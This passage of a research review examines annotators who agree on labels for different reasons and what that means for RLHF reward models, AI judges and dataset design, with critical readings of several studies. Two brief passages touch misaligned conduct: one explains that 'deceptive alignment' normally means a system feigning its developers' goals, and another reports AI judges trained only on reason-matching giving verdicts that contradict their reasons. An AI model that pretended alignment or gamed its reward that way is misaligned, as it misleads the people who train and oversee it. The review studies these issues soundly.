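Properties that a person had not listed also helped predict their choices, more strongly than the ones they had listed. In a second study, Djalal and colleagues gave people a list of properties for insects, tools and sciences, and asked which ones applied. Among the 75 people in the analysis, the properties they selected predicted their choices, while those they rejected did not detectably improve the prediction. People apparently recognize their criteria more easily than they recall them. The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different categories, but it suggests that a checklist of possible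 reasons would work better for this test than a blank text box.

Hampton and Passanisi looked for the same connection less directly and did not find it. In their first study, students rated how typical examples were of six categories and how important different features were. They repeated both tasks two weeks later. For the 20 students in the final analysis, the correlation between a person's two sets of ratings was about 0.6 for each task, compared with about 0.35 between different people. So the students had stable personal views about both examples and features.

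But two students with similar views about the examples were no more likely to have similar views about the features. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.07, compared with 0.09 between unrelated categories, such as fish and sports. If this result holds for annotation, knowing that two people agree about which comments are toxic would barely help predict whether they agree on what makes a comment toxic.

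The true connection is probably stronger. Djalal and colleagues also found correlations near zero with this method, in the same data where swapping people's properties had shown a clear link. They point out that similarity between pairs of people is a noisy measure, and estimate that correcting for the noise would raise the average correlation in Hampton and Passanisi's data to about 0.35. *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* (Hampton, 2020) describes a later study in which 188 students did both tasks for one category before moving on to the next. The correlations were 0.25 for sports and 0.29 for fish, compared with 0.16 between the categories. Oddly, the correlation for sports fell to 0.03 when students were told to base one set of answers on the other.

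Hampton suggests that people may judge examples by overall resemblance but construct something more like a rule when asked which features matter. This fits broader doubts about whether stated reasons reveal how people choose labels, and is a good reason to test annotators on new items rather than rely on comparing their lists of criteria.

### Similarity judgments

One way to test whether people share a concept is to ask them for similarity judgments, which don't require them to explain their reasons. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, used these judgments to estimate how many versions of common concepts exist. They recruited 1,799 people and gave each person one animal or US politician as a target. A person whose target was a finch, for example, decided whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions about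 their target, each of them twice.

Marti and colleagues report that people who answered the same questions twice gave the same answer both times on 88% of them, but that agreement between different people was only 50%. They conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree.

That conclusion cannot be right if the 50% is a simple rate of matching answers. With two options, two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of people who choose the first option. Apart from a tiny correction for sample size, this is never below 50%, and it equals 50% only if opinion is evenly divided. An average of 50% would therefore require an even split on practically every question, but many people evidently agreed on some of them. The lowest figure for any target, 33%, would be impossible. The 50% may come from a different measure, such as one that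 corrects for chance, in which case it is not directly comparable with the 88%.

The main analysis, which does not depend on the 50% figure, sorts people who had the same target into clusters whose members give similar answers. It does not fix the number of clusters in advance, but balances simplicity against accurate prediction of individual answers. A single cluster would be simple but predict those answers badly, while a separate cluster for each person would predict them well but treat every slip as a difference in meaning.

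It does this with a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process, which is named after an imaginary restaurant where customers choose tables one by one. If n people already have a place, then before considering any answers

chance that the next person joins a cluster of k people = k / (n + 1)

chance that the next person starts a new cluster = 1 / (n + 1)

Large clusters therefore tend to grow, and new ones become rarer. The model combines these starting probabilities with the answers, and assumes that two members of a cluster give different answers about as often as one person does when answering the same questions twice. Two people who match on 32 of the 36 questions are as similar as one person answering twice, so they will probably be placed in the same cluster, while two who match on only 20 probably will not.

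Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician, with about 90 people per target. The starting probabilities alone would produce about five clusters in a group that size, but they got similar results with a different starting assumption.

They then estimated how many versions exist in the whole population, with a method that ecologists use to count species they have not yet seen. If many clusters contain only one person, there are probably others that the sample missed. In its basic form, the estimate is

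total = clusters found + ((n − 1) / n) × (clusters of one person)² / (2 × clusters of two people)

If 100 people form ten clusters, including four with one person and two with two people, the formula adds about four unseen clusters, for a total of 14. Marti and colleagues conclude that common concepts each have at least ten to thirty versions, although their estimates for individual words range from about 5 to 50. These totals depend heavily on the number of one-person clusters, some of which may just reflect careless answers.

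The chance that two random people belong to the same cluster is more informative than the number of clusters, because most people could belong to just one or two of them. This chance was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 other people answered yes-or-no questions about the features of the same animals and politicians, and the number of clusters was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

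The participants were largely unaware that others saw things differently. After each similarity question, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. The average guess was around two-thirds for most questions, even when almost nobody agreed. Annotators who understand a label in an unusual way may therefore see no reason to mention how they understand it.

Marti and colleagues probably overestimated the number of lasting differences, because everyone answered both rounds of questions in a single session and could remember some of their earlier answers. Hampton describes experiments by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou in which people's consistency with their own typicality judgments declined over the first 24 hours and then levelled off. If consistency is lower over days than within a session, some of the clusters may reflect passing differences. But Marti and colleagues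 used only ten animals and ten politicians, and more questions might have revealed further differences.

People whose similarity judgments fall into different clusters may still give the same labels. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale would still pick out the same animals as penguins. Similarity judgments are therefore best for finding people who might disagree about new cases. Researchers then need to have those people label actual cases.

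### Does anyone share a concept?

A test for a shared concept is pointless if any measurable difference means that two people have different concepts, because with enough questions, perhaps everyone would fail it. Marti and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, one might expect to find small differences between everyone.

Some philosophers think this is a good reason to reject the standard. Hampton describes an argument, known as the publicity constraint, that two people can disagree about a fact only if they have the same concept. If F and G mean different things by "harmful", then F's claim that the advice about the car is not harmful does not contradict G's claim that it is. Since people do have real disagreements, they must share some concepts.

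One way to allow for this is to separate concepts from beliefs. Many students think that spiders are insects. According to the philosophical view called externalism, they still have the ordinary concept of a spider, because they use the word for the same animals as everyone else, but they hold a false belief about those animals. This works well for spiders, since biologists can determine what a spider is, but is less helpful for "toxic" or "harmful", which have no comparable group of things in nature to fix their meaning. In his later paper, Hampton similarly distinguishes scientific concepts, which are constrained by the physical world, from social ones, which depend on how a community uses them.

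For annotation, it is more useful to ask whether two people's concepts are similar enough for a particular purpose. The philosopher D'Ambrosio, in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*, suggests that the meanings of many words are clouds of closely related definitions rather than single definitions. F's and G's rules could both belong to the cloud around "harmful advice". Whether the difference matters depends on what the labels are for. If only one answer in a thousand on a cookery website could hurt someone other than the reader, F and G are practically interchangeable there, though not on a website about selling used cars.

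Researchers can use this standard to excuse any disagreement unless they specify, before collecting labels, which population of items matters and how much disagreement they will accept beyond what the annotators' own inconsistency would produce. A rate that is acceptable for ordinary items may be far too high for edge cases, and this difference matters especially when people's judgments are used to train AI systems.

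Even if F is similar enough to G, and G to a third annotator, F and the third annotator may not be similar enough to each other. If each differs from G on a different 2% of items, they may differ from each other on 4%. In a chain of eleven people, each of whom differs from the next on 2% of items, the two at the ends could differ on as many as 20%. Researchers therefore have to compare all the pairs, or compare everyone with the same set of reference labels, because a group can pass the test for every neighbouring pair and still include people who do not share the concept closely enough.

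## What follows for human feedback at edge cases?

Edge cases lie near or beyond the boundary of a concept, where its usual criteria conflict or give no answer. Human feedback probably settles them less well than agreement on ordinary cases suggests. Most steps in the argument for this have some evidence behind them, but no study seems to have tested whether people who give different reasons for the same labels on ordinary items choose different labels on unusual ones.

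### The argument

AI developers apply human preferences mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use annotators' choices between responses to train a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then train the AI system to produce responses with high scores. The standard reward model assumes that

chance that people prefer P to Q = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = score of P − score of Q

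Training widens the gap between the responses people chose and the ones they rejected. The annotators' reasons do not enter the calculation. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers train the model on labels for a sample of cases, most of them ordinary.
2. Annotators who choose the same labels on this sample may use different criteria.
3. Different criteria can give different labels on edge cases.
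4. Agreement on the sample therefore overstates how far the feedback settles edge cases.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If someone asks how to descale a kettle, a clear, friendly and practical answer beats a rude and muddled one by all three standards. But suppose someone's dog has died, and they ask whether going to the vet sooner would have saved it. Response P explains that it probably would have, while Response Q consoles the person without answering. The first annotator would choose P and the second Q, but the third would find little to act on in either.

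Comparisons like the one about the kettle don't determine what a reward model will predict for the one about the dog. Suppose the model scores a response as a × information + b × support, and that in every training pair the chosen response is better by one unit on both. The difference in score is then a + b, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit these pairs exactly as well as weights of 0.5 and 1.5, because both give a difference of 2. For the dog, P is one unit better on information and Q is one unit better on support, so P's score minus Q's is a − b. With the first set of weights, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer P, and with the second, 27%.

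Something similar may have happened with response length. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, which is the source of the expert reasons used to test AI judges. In its English-language parts, the responses annotators preferred were on average 9% to 19% longer than those they rejected, perhaps because longer responses contained more relevant information. An AI system trained with a reward model based on these parts wrote responses more than three times as long as before. In the multilingual part, preferred responses were only 4% longer, and training on it left length almost unchanged. The annotators had compared responses of fairly similar length, so we can't tell from their choices whether they valued length itself or the information that came with it.

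Because edge cases are rare, disagreement on them barely lowers the overall agreement rate. If edge cases make up 2% of a sample, and two annotators agree on 95% of ordinary comparisons but only 50% of edge cases, their overall agreement is still 94.1%.

Filtering the data can then remove much of the remaining disagreement. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three to five people rated each pair from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another. They dropped any pair where those three still differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. If five people give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, this procedure keeps the first three and records a clear preference for response 1, although two of the five preferred response 2. The dataset's weighted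 kappa of 0.89 measures agreement among the ratings left after this filtering.

### Which steps have direct evidence?

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reward models learn from labels on mostly ordinary cases | Direct for the use of labels; the share of edge cases varies by dataset |
| Annotators who agree may use different criteria | Direct for stated reasons, mostly indirect for the criteria people actually use |
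| Different criteria give different labels on edge cases | True of some possible cases by definition; a little direct evidence on real ones |
| Different reasons on ordinary items predict different labels on edge cases | No known test |

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety datasets contain too many clear extremes, such as graphic violence and harmless requests, and too few cases in between. The researchers wrote 150 requests to an AI system, mostly in this middle range, and had 100 people rate how harmful each one was from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for requests designed to be moderately or fairly harmful, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Some of this pattern comes from the scale itself, since ratings can't vary much when the average is close to 0 or 100.

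The same study provides some evidence, independent of the reasons people give, that annotators use different criteria. Li and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to different features of a request. Those who put authority and power above the welfare of others reacted more strongly to sexual content, and less strongly to harm to children and to unfairness. These effects were small. Features of the request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while annotators' traits alone explained about 2%. But the 2% covers only the traits the researchers measured, and two people with the same background and values can still use different criteria.

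*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that an unstated assumption can change people's preferences. In one example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. An annotator who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the short road, and one who expects mistakes should prefer the long one. On a wide, flat road, the same two people would have no reason to disagree. In an experiment, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred. In simulations, assuming that the agent would behave perfectly often led to worse behaviour after training, which supports the claim that differences in annotators' assumptions can affect a trained system. However, the researchers induced the beliefs and did not check whether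 people with different beliefs agreed on ordinary cases.

Hong and colleagues come closest to testing whether annotators' reasons on items they agree about predict their disagreements on other items. They found an association between reasons and labels, but measured both on the same items. A direct test would group annotators by their reasons on items where they all agree, then check whether the groups predict who disagrees with whom on disputed items. Researchers could try this with VariErr, but its four annotators make only six pairs, so a larger group would be much better.

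### AI judges with the right answer and different reasons

Some developers now use language models as judges in place of human annotators. Wang and colleagues tested 19 such models using their method of matching reasons one to one. Each model compared the two responses in each of 1,000 HelpSteer3 items, chose the better one and listed its reasons. The researchers then measured what share of the human experts' reasons each model had also given.

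The best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Models that chose the preferred response about equally often could differ widely in how many reasons they recovered. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap.

For example, on the item about advertisements for "Tips", o3 and o3-mini both chose response B, as the experts had. o3 listed three of the experts' four points, including that response A exceeded the 100-character limit, while o3-mini listed none. o3-mini's reasons included B's use of emoji and a heading in B that described its advertisements as under 100 characters. If B had kept that heading but exceeded the limit, o3-mini's reason about the heading would still have favoured B, but o3's reason about the limit would not.

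Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually refers to a system that pretends to share its developers' goals, and nothing in this experiment suggests pretence. The models' lists also don't prove how they reached their verdicts, because models, like people, may give reasons that did not determine their choice.

The 40% is also hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Wang and colleagues compared the models with the experts but did not compare the experts with one another, so the experts' lists are an uncertain standard. Each list also combines several evaluators' criticisms. If a new expert would recover 45% of such a list, the best models are nearly as close to the experts as the experts are to each other, but if a new expert would recover 90%, the models are far behind. The high kappa for HelpSteer3 does not show which is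 the case, because it measures agreement on which response is better and by how much, not on the reasons.

The gap between o3 and o3-mini is more informative because both models were compared against the same lists. Some of the gap could still come from how the models present their reasons, since a judge that explains its choice by praising the better response will match few items on a list of faults.

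### Training on reasons as well as labels

Wang and colleagues then trained two AI judges in two ways. In one version, a judge earned a reward for choosing the response that the experts preferred. In the other, the reward was

reward = score for matching the experts' reasons × (1 if the choice is right, 0 if it is wrong)

The judge's reasons scored higher when the matching ones came near the top of its list. Rewarding reasons alone did not work, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

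During training, both versions earned almost the same reward for correct choices, but they differed on harder tests. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle faults without being biased by an attractive style, training on reasons raised the larger judge's accuracy from 84.9% to 87.1%. On JudgeBench, which has difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 82.0%. The smaller judge gained 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench.

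This is the best available demonstration that agreement on a sample can hide differences that matter elsewhere, although it concerns AI judges, not people. Two judges that did about equally well on the training items performed differently on new ones. The result doesn't show that matching human reasons caused the improvement, because a list of specific faults contains much more information than a single preference, and any accurate list might have had the same effect.

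The experts' reasons carried over only weakly when the researchers tested the judges on a new kind of task, creative writing, with reasons from a different group of annotators.

| Share of human reasons recovered | Before this training | Trained on choices only | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

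Training on reasons added 12.1 points on HelpSteer3 but only 1.4 on creative writing, where most of its advantage over training on choices alone came from avoiding a decline. Training on choices alone made the judges' reasons less like people's, even as their choices improved.

Wang and colleagues also used each version of the larger judge to train another language model. The model trained with the judge that had learned from reasons scored 69.1% on a test of creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the other model. On a set of hard general requests, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

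### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Developers could collect more labels on edge cases, but they would then need to know which labels to trust. Ghafouri and colleagues report that in PluriHarms, filtering out inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6% of cases.

To measure inconsistency, they grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person and theme, they calculated

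inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected for the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

They then simulated panels of five people, counting a request as harmful or not by whether most ratings fell above or below the midpoint of 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of the annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11%. Panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11 requests. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure appears to combine them.

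Some of these changes would probably occur with any half of the annotators, because a slightly different panel can change the result of a close vote. The simulation did not include a randomly chosen half for comparison. But the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the two halves differed systematically.

The difference might arise because annotators use different criteria. Suppose one request asks about the history of gunpowder and another asks how to build a pipe bomb. An annotator who judges by topic might rate both at 80, while one who judges each request separately might rate them at 5 and 95. The formula would tend to classify the first annotator as more consistent, although both follow a rule. Judging by topic would also produce higher ratings overall, because mild requests on alarming subjects would count as harmful. If this explains part of the result,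 the filter removes one of the two criteria along with any noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues found better evidence of real inconsistency in ratings of differently worded requests for the same thing. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three such pairs of requests, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. This evidence is limited because it covers only three pairs, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

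Consistency checks can't find every annotator who uses a different criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them all.

### When several responses are acceptable

Some questions have more than one good answer because people can reasonably apply different criteria. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it is about the larger country formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A system trained towards a single best answer would learn only one of these.

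The researchers recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and used 107 prompts on sensitive local subjects, such as language, religion and work. Three participants judged each prompt, which made 321 sets of judgments. They said whether each of three AI responses to the prompt was acceptable and briefly explained why. They could accept all three responses, or none. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses each had majority support, so choosing one winner would discard at least one other response that most of the participants accepted.

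The finding that 79% of prompts had two or more responses accepted by a majority is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because random choices would produce about the same figure. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a given response would have won a majority 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. Requiring unanimity strengthens the evidence only slightly, since 21% of prompts had more than one unanimously accepted response, compared with 18% expected by chance.

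Participants' written explanations suggest that they had reasons for their choices. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. The study shows that people often accept more than one response when the format allows it, but not that they agree on which responses are acceptable.

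Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. A reward model can give two acceptable responses nearly equal scores. The loss that Chua and colleagues describe occurs only if developers reduce the judgments to a single best response, or if later training amplifies small differences in score.

The study is about different acceptable answers rather than different reasons for accepting one answer. But the researchers collected an explanation for every rating, so they could compare the reasons of participants who accepted the same response.

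### Wrong labels on close pairs do more damage

Even a modest number of unreliable labels could matter if they fall on the hardest cases. Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF after reversing 30% of the labels. Wu reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest differences in reward score in one version, and of the pairs with the smallest differences in another.

Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs changed which response a small reward model preferred on 23% of test pairs, while reversing them on the closest pairs changed its preference on 40%. Choosing at random would change about 50%, so the second reversal left little of the original signal. A larger reward model showed the same pattern.

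Ordinary tests may not reveal such damage. When Wu reversed a random 10% of labels, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but its preferences changed on 11% of test pairs.

These results do not transfer directly to annotators with different criteria. A pair is close in this experiment if a reward model gives its two responses similar scores, whether or not people doubted which was better. A pair can also be close because both responses are equally dull. Reversing the label on every close pair is also much more severe than a split among annotators, which leaves many labels unchanged. The experiment shows that errors concentrated on close pairs are harmful, but not how many such errors different criteria cause.

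### Reasons to expect less trouble

One objection to this argument is that annotators' reasons may be compatible. Someone who mentions only accuracy may also care about kindness, and may weigh the two much as a colleague does. Their labels on edge cases might then agree, even if their written reasons differed on every ordinary item. The experts who reviewed toxic comments, for example, often accepted one another's answers.

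Combining many people's labels may also cancel out individual criteria. If half the annotators put more weight on information and half put more on support, a reward model could learn equal weights and predict an even split over the response about the dog, which would accurately summarize the group. But the model can learn those weights only from pairs in which one response is more informative and the other is more supportive, so asking a thousand more people about the kettle would not help. Large datasets contain many such conflicts, so the problem should be worst for kinds of conflict that are rare or new.

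In reply to a similar objection, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the differences they found lean in one direction, so averaging does not remove them. This is correct, but the lean is a problem only if the average of the whole group is the wrong target. If the more permissive annotators have a defensible view of harm, including them makes the result more representative.

Developers can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a program against tests, so annotators' reasons for preferring an answer don't matter there. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that rule-based rewards of this kind already replace human preferences in such areas. These checks apply to unusual problems as well as ordinary ones. There is no comparable check for whether a story is engaging or a reply to a grieving person is kind.

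### Extending a policy, supplying evidence or holding authority

Whether annotators need to share reasons also depends on why their judgments count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators and uses them to decide when label agreement is a suitable test of quality. Annotators may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, as a representative group entitled to decide how a system behaves.

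| Role of the annotators | What a label on an edge case should match | Do they need to share reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' policy | What the designers would have decided | Yes, they need the designers' criteria |
| Evidence about facts | The truth | No, but their reasons need to be sound |
| Evidence about a community's views | The range of views in the community | No, differences are part of what is being measured |
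| Authority | What the group would decide about that case | No, but the group has to consider the case |

Differences in annotators' reasons are most harmful when annotators extend a policy to cases it doesn't cover. Coyne cites OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose designers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. The agreement test could have admitted people who chose the same labels as the designers for different reasons. The chat room was a better safeguard because it gave annotators the designers' view of cases where those reasons would lead to different labels.

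For questions of fact, it can be an advantage when annotators reach the same label for different reasons. If one doctor rejects a drug dose because of the patient's weight and another because of a second medicine, their agreement is stronger evidence than if both had relied on the same table, which might contain a mistake. Each reason still has to be sound. If two people reject the dose because it "looks high", they agree on the reason but provide little evidence that the dose is wrong.

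When annotators represent a community or hold authority, low agreement on rationales is not a sign of failure. Legislators can vote for a law for different reasons, and the law is still valid. But their vote does not settle a case that none of them considered. If a reward model extends the annotators' labels to such a case, the result depends on how the model generalizes, and the group has not authorized it. Developers who want the group's decision have to ask the group about that case, or at least about cases of the same kind.

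Instructions often don't make clear what role annotators should take. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but weren't told whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment. On most requests, all three would lead to the same label. They could lead to different labels when, in one of Coyne's examples, an AI system must either take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. An annotator following a company policy of avoiding politics would prefer the refusal, while one judging by the facts would prefer the answer. An annotator who sees the task as a vote on how AI systems should treat political questions might choose either.

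## What should be done when labels agree and reasons differ?

When annotators agree on labels but give different reasons, the team first has to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. The next step depends on what the labels are for. A team that needs one policy applied consistently should check whether the different reasons would lead to different labels on other items and, if so, settle the rule. A team that is surveying people's views should keep each annotator's reasons alongside the labels.

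### Preserving judgments or applying one rule

Perspectivists, including Valerio Basile, Federico Cabitza and Barbara Plank, want datasets to keep annotators' differing judgments. Basile and colleagues define the weak version so broadly that even a meeting where experts settle on a single label counts, as long as everyone could give their opinion first. The strong version keeps every label. Its supporters argue that a majority vote presents the majority's opinion as fact, and that disagreement is useful information about borderline cases. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which applies strong perspectivism to people's reactions to political images, reserves it for evaluative questions, while Basile and colleagues extend it to medical diagnosis.

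*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that the choice between descriptive and prescriptive annotation should depend on the dataset's purpose. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own view, which suits a researcher studying opinions. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a written rule, which suits a social media company enforcing its content policy. The paper mainly objects to leaving the choice open, because the resulting dataset is neither a survey of beliefs nor a consistent application of a policy.

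They tested the difference by giving 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Is the post hateful, in your personal view? | None | 74% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

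The detailed guidelines increased agreement, but asking about criteria did not by itself, since the control group agreed no more than the descriptive group. However, the experiment measured only labels, and two people can follow the same guidelines and call a post hateful under different clauses.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators normally don't record which guideline they applied, and proposes that they do. Since the guidelines form a fixed list, this would make rationale agreement as easy to measure as label agreement. The records would also help when the policy changes. If a company dropped its guideline on slurs, it could find the posts that annotators had called hateful for that reason alone, instead of relabeling everything.

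### The best objection to each side

Perspectivists can object that written rules never cover every case, and that someone has to choose whose belief becomes the rule. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues describe the first problem in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), where they wrote instructions for judging whether a web page is relevant to a search. They kept clarifying difficult cases, but every new batch of pages produced more. Workers found the long instructions frustrating, and the final version was very short. They note that Google's far longer guidelines for similar work still contain the phrase "use your judgment" 22 times. When no rule covers a case, annotators fall back on their own criteria, and high agreement elsewhere gives nobody a reason to check.

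Defenders of prescriptive annotation can reply that different labels don't necessarily reflect different perspectives. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that without a correct answer, it is hard to tell a difference in belief from a mistake. A few annotators also can't represent a population. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators for questions with two options, so that a majority can be statistically significant. Even a unanimous vote among five annotators would occur one time in 16 if they all chose by tossing a coin.

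In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on modelling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that observed disagreement can mix perspective with confusion and fatigue. They describe three families of model. The first estimates a hidden correct label and each annotator's error rate, the second predicts each annotator's labels separately, and the third places annotators in a shared space according to how they label. If two people always choose the same labels for different reasons, any of these models, if trained only on labels, will not distinguish between them, so keeping every label does not capture within-label variation.

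Neither side's usual practice would detect when annotators choose the same label for different reasons. Prescriptive teams revise their guidelines when labels disagree, so these cases never prompt a revision. Basile and colleagues recommend collecting more than labels, but their examples are ratings such as confidence and difficulty, not reasons.

### VariErr: asking annotators to judge explanations

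*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to separate mistakes from legitimate variation. For the VariErr dataset, four annotators produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation for 500 NLI items. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the pairs for every item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

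The researchers then applied two standards to each pair of label and explanation. A pair is self-validated if the annotator who wrote it still accepts it, and peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. The researchers count a label as an error if none of its explanations is self-validated.

| Pairs included | Explanations | Distinct labels across the 500 items | Label alpha |
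|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,933 | 878 | 0.35 |
| Self-validated | 1,712 | 749 | 0.50 |
| Peer-validated | 1,601 | 642 | 0.69 |

The annotators themselves later judged 129 of the 878 labels (15%) to be errors. Much variation remained after these were removed, with an average of 1.5 labels per item. The rise in alpha is less informative, because removing labels that colleagues reject raises agreement almost by definition.

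The two standards can conflict. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5. That annotator later rejected this explanation, presumably after noticing that "as low as" sets no upper limit, but two colleagues accepted it. The label is therefore an error by the first standard but valid by the second.

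Because annotators judge explanations, they can reject a reason without removing the label it supports. Annotators rejected 221 of their own explanations. At least 129 of these belonged to labels that were also rejected, so up to 92 were poor reasons for labels that were kept because of another annotator's explanation. Checking only the labels would have missed all of these poor reasons.

However, an annotator can accept an explanation without sharing it. Annotators B and C on the hunches item might each agree that the other's argument makes sense but still decide by their own. VariErr's second round finds bad reasons, but it can't show whether two good ones reflect different criteria. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform, though seeing four explanations side by side may still change an annotator's mind.

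Outside judges can instead sort mistakes from differences of opinion. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, examined 200 web pages on which the combined label from five crowd workers contradicted an official assessor's. Two of the researchers first judged each page themselves, then read the workers' rationales. They sided with the official assessor in 51.5% of cases. They attributed 21.5% to the assessor's error and 20% to subjective considerations, such as how much relevant material is enough. Treating every departure from an expert label as a mistake would therefore have been wrong in many cases. The comparison is uneven, though, because only the workers had given reasons.

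Chew and colleagues offer a statistical check of whether a task behaves as if it had one correct answer or a different one for each person. The check, which has also been tried on VariErr, can help a team decide whether to combine labels, but it can't be used to tell whether annotators' reasons match.

### Training classifiers on graded rationales

Models might learn something from annotators' reasons. Muscato and colleagues trained hate-speech classifiers on HateXplain and HateBRXplain in two main ways. Majority training used the most common label and the words that most annotators had highlighted. Graded training used the share of annotators who chose each label and weighted each word by how many of them had highlighted it.

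They did this with two existing methods. Supervised rational attention (SRA) simultaneously trains a model to choose labels and to focus on the words people highlighted. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first trains the model to fill in hidden parts of the highlights, then on labels. The table gives one graded version of each.

| Dataset and method | Training | Accuracy on majority label | Distance from annotators' label shares (lower is better) | IoU F1 | Ranking score for highlighted words |
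|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, SRA | Majority | 0.696 | 0.180 | 0.539 | 0.753 |
| | Graded | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.530 | 0.798 |
| English, MRP | Majority | 0.704 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.745 |
| | Graded | 0.704 | 0.139 | 0.498 | 0.435 |
| Portuguese, SRA | Majority | 0.904 | 0.061 | 0.716 | 0.831 |
| | Graded | 0.909 | 0.048 | 0.429 | 0.814 |
| Portuguese, MRP | Majority | 0.902 | 0.056 | 0.447 | 0.607 |
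| | Graded | 0.918 | 0.064 | 0.347 | 0.526 |

Graded training helped SRA predict how annotators' labels would split, in both languages, but made MRP slightly worse at this. Accuracy on the majority label hardly changed. In Portuguese, graded training made both methods' highlights less like people's. These results show a clear benefit only for SRA's label predictions, although Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer representations generally do better.

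The same model can look like a success or a failure depending on which metric is reported. For MRP in English, graded training more than tripled IoU F1 but cut the ranking score from 0.745 to 0.435. IoU F1 depends on an overlap threshold and on a cut-off for which words count as highlighted by the model. The ranking score uses every possible cut-off to measure whether the model gives more weight to the words annotators highlighted than to other words.

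A metric designed for disagreement can also reward ignoring it. Muscato and colleagues define soft accuracy as

soft accuracy = the sum over labels of (share of annotators who chose it × probability the model gives it)

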